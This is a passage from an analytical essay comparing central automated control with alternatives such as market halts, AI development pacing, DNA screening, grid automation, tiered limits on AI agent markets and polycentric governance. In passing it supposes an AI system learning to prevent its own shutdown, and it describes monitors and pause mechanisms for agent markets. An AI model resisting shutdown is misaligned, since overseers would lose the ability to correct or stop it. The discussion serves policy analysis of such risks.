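The formula treats every catastrophe as equally bad, even if people could recover from some but not others. Suppose a technological catastrophe destroyed only a tenth of the future's value, while a failure of the controller destroyed all of it. With the yearly risks of 0.2 and 0.02 per cent, the highest acceptable one-off risk would fall from 16.5 to about 1.6 per cent.

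The case for a central controller is stronger if people can actually switch it off. If they could undo half of its failures before any lasting harm occurred, they could accept a 33 per cent chance of failure instead of 16.5 per cent. But it is hard to know beforehand whether a shutdown would work. A switch that worked in every test might fail against a system that had learned to prevent its use, or against a dictator who had posted guards around it.

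Waiting also has value, because people can usually introduce central control later but may be unable to remove it. Suppose a controller built today would have a 10 per cent one-off risk, and ten more years of research would halve that risk. Building it now would give an 88.2 per cent chance of a safe century, and waiting would give 91.5 per cent. Waiting would be better as long as the research brought the one-off risk below about 8.4 per cent.

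If the yearly risk were 1 per cent and the controller would cut it to 0.1 per cent, the ten-year delay would be much more dangerous. Research would then have to bring the one-off risk below about 1.5 per cent to make the delay worthwhile. A high yearly risk therefore strengthens the case for control while weakening the case for waiting, so a government that overestimated the danger would be too willing to adopt central control and too unwilling to wait for the research. Caplan similarly fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday could become the justification for a world government, and he thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction.

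Some outcomes may also be worse than extinction, as Caplan suggests an eternity of totalitarianism might be. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a good future is worth 1, the highest acceptable risk falls from 16.5 to 8.2 per cent if the controller's failure would lead to a future worth −1, and to 1.5 per cent if it would lead to one worth −10. There is no agreed way to choose these values. Someone who thinks life under a permanent tyranny would still be worth living should give that future a positive value, and can then accept a risk above 16.5 per cent.

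The formula compares central control with doing nothing, which is seldom the only alternative. Suppose several separate systems could reduce the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.05 per cent without adding a one-off risk. The chance of a safe century would then be 95.1 per cent. Central control that cut the yearly risk to 0.02 per cent would do better only if its one-off risk was below 3 per cent.

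## Alternatives to central automated control

Premise 2 of the necessity argument is that slower measures, taken beforehand, cannot prevent a fast catastrophe. This is false for any threat that people can slow down, deprive of materials or withstand. Even where only machines are fast enough, they may not need a central controller. Each alternative has worked in some cases and failed in others, and the failures show which threats it suits.

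### Trading halts

The Flash Crash of 2010 did not trigger America's market-wide trading halts, because the thresholds were too high. Regulators lowered them, and since 2013 a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has stopped all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The halts cover every exchange, so sellers cannot move to one that is still open.

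The 7 per cent halt went off four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date | Time of halt in New York | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

Trading resumed in an orderly way after each of the four halts, and the index never reached the 13 per cent threshold. But prices fell further after three of them. A pause can stop programs from selling in response to one another's sales, and it gives people time to read the news. Prices may still fall if the news is bad, and nobody knows how far they would have fallen without the halts.

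China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016, and regulators suspended it after four trading days. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market until the next day. On 4 January the index fell 5 per cent, trading stopped, and within minutes of reopening the fall reached 7 per cent. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the whole trading day lasted less than half an hour.

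The thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, the Chinese market was only 2 points from closing for the day, while an American market at the same stage is 13 points away. If the index moves randomly and typically changes by about 3 points over the rest of the day, it has about a 50 per cent chance of falling another 2 points at some point, and far less than a 1 per cent chance of falling another 13. Real markets jump more than this model allows, but the contrast would remain. A trader who expects to lose 4 points by being trapped overnight, and 1 point by selling at once, is better off selling if the chance of closure is above 25 per cent. Each such sale brings the closure nearer and gives other traders a reason to sell, which economists call the magnet effect.

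### Slower trading

Exchanges can also build a constant delay into trading. The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. This gives the exchange time to update its prices before the fastest traders can exploit old ones.

In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a more thorough change, in which exchanges would collect orders and match them in batches, perhaps ten times a second. They found that price gaps between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund tracking the same index in New York lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, while the profit from each gap hardly changed. Firms were spending heavily on speed to compete for the same profit. With ten auctions a second, a trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival would benefit only if news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds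 before an auction, or one time in a thousand.

Batch auctions would weaken the race for speed, but they wouldn't have stopped the fund's program from selling into a falling market in the Flash Crash. Ten auctions a second is also far too fast for people. Taiwan's stock exchange ran much slower batches, one every five seconds, until it changed to continuous trading in March 2020. An exchange that slows down alone may lose business to faster ones, and IEX handles only a small share of American trading.

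### Slowing the development of AI

An exchange can impose a delay because every order has to pass through it. AI development has no equivalent checkpoint. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace it. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). It does not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

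Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that delay would be more useful now than when people first proposed it in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so an extra year would have given researchers little to study. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to understand. He thinks that even one or two more years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access. It then calls for common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally for an agreement that includes authoritarian states.

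None of this needs automated coordination. A training run takes months, and people decide when to start it. Governments have already delayed the release of models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials judged its capabilities similar. But a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk took a similar view when he endorsed Amodei's call. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

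#### What a waiting period would do

These proposals respond to the fear of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a legal limit on how fast this can happen. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that developers could not use a much more capable new model to help build later ones for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, though it describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

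Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once full self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 90 days would total about a year and a half, which is within the range Amodei says would help.

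If progress is accelerating, these totals understate the effect of a fixed wait. Suppose the next generation takes 180 days to develop, and each later one takes two thirds as long as the one before.

| Wait after each generation | Time for six generations | Time for the sixth alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 493 days | 24 days |
| 14 days | 577 days | 38 days |
| 90 days | 1,033 days | 114 days |

The wait limits how many further generations can fit into 540 days, because each must take at least as long as the wait. Without it, there would be no limit. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running away, and this part of the comparison is fair. But the table assumes that all progress stops during the wait. In practice, researchers could keep working with older models, so the real delay would be shorter.

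#### The objection that rivals will not stop

A company that waits may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company can risk slowing down alone. While Anthropic was delaying, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plan. The same account says that, by Amodei's estimate, American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies waited 90 days with each generation of models, and all of that time was lost, a six-month lead would be gone after two generations and a twelve-month lead after four.

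Governments have shown little sign of joining in. President Trump rejected the slowdown in September, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) had predicted this, arguing that pauses were futile because many countries would never give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing.

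Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a state can influence whether its rival races. Racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but it also makes an opponent more likely to race, while offers of cooperation and careful deterrence can make it less likely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Both replies depend on whether each side can see what the other is doing. According to thezvi, even willing companies have not given the evaluators inside them the full access an employee would have, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A Chinese company would have more reason to refuse an American evaluator.

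Slowing AI is therefore possible in principle, and premise 2 is wrong if it means that nothing slower than a machine could work. The weaker claim, that governments and companies will not slow down in practice, has held up much better so far, but more automation would not make them agree to do so.

A legal speed limit could also create a new centre of power. Brivael Le Pogam, who runs an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who could block it, according to Freedom Bunker. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

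### Restricting the means

Governments can control the materials an attacker would need without restricting research. Plutonium is the classic example, and DNA may now be the most important. Scientists have built viruses from mail-order DNA, including poliovirus in 2002 and later horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, formed in 2009, compare every order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Software flags suspicious orders, and a person decides whether to fill them. Each company runs its own screening under a shared standard, so no single body controls all of it.

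Members of the consortium are commonly said to make up about 80 per cent of the market. Their screening would stop a smaller share of attackers, because an attacker would choose a supplier that didn't screen. In a test of the system reported in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt used simple methods to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them.

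In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise their genes. The researchers worked with the software's makers to fix it before publishing, and the improved versions caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so it isn't clear how many would have been harmful. The episode shows that defenders who look for such gaps can find and largely close them within months.

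Better screening software at one company cannot catch a dangerous DNA order that a customer splits among ten suppliers, because each supplier sees only a harmless-looking part. The suppliers would have to pool some information about their orders, which they could do without central direction. Laboratory machines that make DNA on the premises are a harder problem, because their users bypass the suppliers and nothing is screened unless the manufacturer builds screening into each machine.

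### Favouring defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) that people should speed up work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples include cleaner indoor air, vaccines and software that can be proven free of certain flaws. He wants these defences to work without a central authority that decides who is dangerous, because such an authority could later attack the people it protects.

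Clean air shows the appeal of protection without central control. Suppose each person with a new airborne disease would infect four others. If filters and ultraviolet lamps prevent 60 per cent of infections, each case causes 1.6 more. If masks or a partly effective vaccine prevent 40 per cent of the remainder, the number falls to 0.96 and the outbreak dies out. These measures would work whether the pathogen came from a laboratory, a terrorist or an animal, and they would not require surveillance of potential terrorists. This is close to the "general" protection that Bostrom thinks partial measures cannot give, though only against diseases that spread through the air.

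For a disease that starts at ten infections per case, the same measures would reduce that number to 2.4, which is not enough to stop it spreading. Somebody also has to pay for the filters years before they are needed, and some threats, such as nuclear weapons, may have no good defence at any price.

Buterin himself wanted a fallback for superintelligence. In a follow-up essay in 2025, he suggested that governments might one day need to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needed new signatures every week from three international bodies, and the signatures would work for all of the machines or none. This would be centralised automated control, but the controllers could not favour one country's computers or direct what any computer did. Any one of the three bodies could stop all the machines by withholding its signature,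 so the design protects better against a controller that seizes power than against one that blackmails the world with a shutdown.

### Local automation on a power grid

Power grids show how machines can coordinate within seconds without a central command. Most large generators on the European grid turn in step, and the current alternates 50 times a second. When a power station fails, the others briefly supply the missing energy from the motion of their rotors, so they all slow down and the frequency falls. Suppose the grid loses 2 per cent of its generation, and the energy stored in the rotors could meet full demand for five seconds. The frequency then starts to fall at

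50 × 0.02 / (2 × 5) = 0.1 hertz per second

Each generator has a governor, which measures the grid's frequency and raises output as the frequency falls. Governors are commonly set so that a 5 per cent drop in frequency would raise output by the generator's full capacity. If a 50-hertz grid loses 2 per cent of its generation, the frequency therefore has to drop by only 2 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.05 hertz, for the remaining generators to replace it, provided they all take part and have capacity to spare. They share the work in proportion to their size, without exchanging messages. Control rooms then take some minutes to bring the frequency back to 50 hertz.

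If the governors cannot make up the shortfall and the frequency falls to about 49 hertz, relays begin to disconnect customers in stages. Each relay acts on its own measurement. This works without a central controller because the frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the grid, so a local reading shows how much power the whole system lacks.

#### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The blackout of Spain and Portugal started with a voltage problem, and voltage varies from place to place. Grids control voltage largely through *reactive power*, the power that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and so raise the voltage, while generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it.

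That morning, operators had damped an unusual oscillation on the grid. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by European grid operators and regulators, the measures worked but left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Several safeguards against high voltage were missing or weak. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power only in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have. The reactors had to be switched by hand. When the voltage began to climb quickly, only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest.

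| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12.32.57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12.33.16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12.33.17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12.33.19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12.33.21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

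Generators disconnected automatically as protection against high voltage. Each disconnected generator stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others. Spain allowed its main lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators would disconnect. Many of the protective settings also differed from the official requirements or did not suit the grid's needs.

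The frequency then fell to 48 hertz and the relays began to disconnect customers, as Carbon Brief describes. Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, says that the relays worked correctly on its network. But the investigation found that disconnecting customers could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The relays' shared rule was designed for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers helps with a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to push the voltage up further.

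Local protective devices still kept the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe, according to T&amp;D World's *The Iberian Outage*. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* reports no significant disturbance in the rest of the continent.

Either a central computer or an automatic switch on each reactor might have connected the reactors in time. ENTSO-E's investigators recommend better voltage control, better settings and closer exchange of data, and say the technology already exists. They mostly propose more local automation and better rules for it. Inspectors would have to check that thousands of owners follow the rules, which many in Spain had not done, but they can do that over months.

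### Limits inside markets of AI agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind want to build similar protections into markets where AI agents trade with one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of narrower agents that buy one another's services, in which case testing any single agent would not reveal it.

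One proposal is to place tiered automatic limits on a market of agents. If monitors detected a sudden rise in transactions, or one group of agents taking over a resource, the market would first charge those agents more or slow them down. In a serious case it would pause all non-essential activity and restart only after somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Agents would also need a verified owner and a deposit, which they would lose if they misbehaved. Barriers would divide the market into compartments, much as switches divide a power grid.

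Nobody has tried this proposal at scale. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on every interaction, which could discourage agents from flooding a market with offers but would do little against a conspiracy. A tax of a tenth of a cent on each of the 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026 would have totaled about $70. Barriers between the agents would have mattered much more, if they had held.

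The scheme is also partly centralised, since it relies on a single directory of identities and on someone with authority to pause the whole market. It covers only agents inside the market. Careful agents may be slower and more expensive, as the researchers admit, which gives their owners a reason to trade somewhere with fewer rules.

### Governing through many centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying how people share fisheries, pastures and water. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she showed that many communities had avoided depleting these resources without state control or private ownership. Farmers around Valencia, for example, have shared irrigation water for centuries and settle disputes in their own weekly court. Successful communities tended to have clear membership, rules that fitted local conditions, and a say for users in changing those rules. Members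 monitored one another, punished first offences lightly and had cheap ways to settle disputes. Larger systems organized such groups in layers. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for these principles.

Ostrom also described failures, and she didn't think the lessons transferred easily to the whole world. In a 1999 article, she and four colleagues listed the obstacles. There are far more people to organise, they have less in common, and change comes faster. International agreements usually need every party's consent. There is also only one planet, so people can't learn from mistakes made elsewhere, as villages can.

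How harm adds up may matter even more than scale. Dividing control among many centres works well where damage builds up gradually, but much less well where a single lapse is disastrous. If 1 per cent of fishers cheat, the lake loses a few fish, but if one country in a hundred lets a deadly pathogen escape, that may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

#### Restraint without a world government

Some people who work on AI safety believe that only a world government with mass surveillance could stop dangerous AI. Others reply that communities could agree not to build it. They argue that people share needs and a long history of dealing with one another, so coordinating should be easier for them than building a powerful machine that reliably coordinates them. This argument has some force against the hope that a friendly superintelligence will solve the problem, because that plan also requires people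 to refrain from building a superintelligence until somebody knows how to make it friendly.

Coordination without central automated control has precedents. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and researchers largely complied until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar the next year. But the pause lasted only months and the field was small. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 required much more of its members but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it.

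Frontier AI is closer to the biologists' case in one way, since only a few companies can afford to train the largest models and their data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could watch those buildings without watching everyone else. This advantage may not last. If a model costs $1 billion to train and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds a year, a group with $1 million could match it in a little over six years. Restraint by a small community can therefore delay the danger, but the delay is valuable only if people use it to find a defence.

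Thierer also prefers many bodies to one global regulator. He recommends constant communication, professional standards and informal agreements, and rejects both worldwide bans and mass surveillance. But he wants the United States to match its adversaries' capabilities. If every country follows that advice, many bodies will govern how people use AI, but none will slow its development.

### Six threats compared

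| Threat | Does the harm outrun people? | Is there slower prevention? | Must the response be central? | Can people undo a wrong response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | Yes, sometimes within minutes | Yes: repair the flaw first | No, but nearly every network must take part | Usually: unblock the traffic |
| Market crash | Yes, at its fastest | Partly: limits on speed and on automatic selling | Within a market: a halt must cover every exchange | Mostly: reopen, though some losses remain |
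| Grid fault | Yes, within seconds | Yes: spare capacity and better settings | Not at first; recovery needs central coordination | Partly: restoring power takes hours |
| Engineered pathogen | Usually not, unless it spreads unseen | Yes: screening, clean air, vaccines | No, but gaps anywhere are dangerous | A delayed order, yes; a long lockdown, only partly |
| Missile attack | Almost: people have minutes | Yes: arms control, and forces that survive a first strike | Within each state | No |
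| Rapid AI progress | Not while companies train models; perhaps once agents act | Yes, if rivals agree to wait | No, but all the leading developers must take part | Mostly: resume work, though a lost lead may not return |

Every row includes some slower form of prevention, so premise 2 is false as a general claim. It comes closest to being true for a worm that exploits a previously unknown flaw. No row requires a single global controller, but several require nearly everyone to follow the same rule, and somebody may have to compel those who refuse.

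The last column matters most for deciding what to automate. The safest automatic response is often to stop and let a person restart the system, as exchanges do, but only where stopping does little harm. A market can close for 15 minutes, and a DNA order or a training run can wait for weeks, but a power grid cannot stop safely. After the blackout in Spain, the grid was not fully restored until four o'clock the next morning, according to Power Peak Digest, and Heise's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports at least seven indirect deaths, three of them from the fumes of emergency generators. An aircraft's controls cannot stop safely in flight either. A missile system can safely withhold a launch on a false alarm, but restarting the system cannot recall a missile already launched.

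If a system shuts itself down when it detects danger, an attacker who can fake the danger can trigger a shutdown. Where a shutdown would hurt people, designers need to prepare a reduced state that still works, such as a section of grid that can run alone or a hospital with its own generator. The same applies to AI. Companies can pause a training run today without endangering anyone, but if hospitals and power grids come to depend on AI agents, a pause that included those agents could do as much harm as a blackout.
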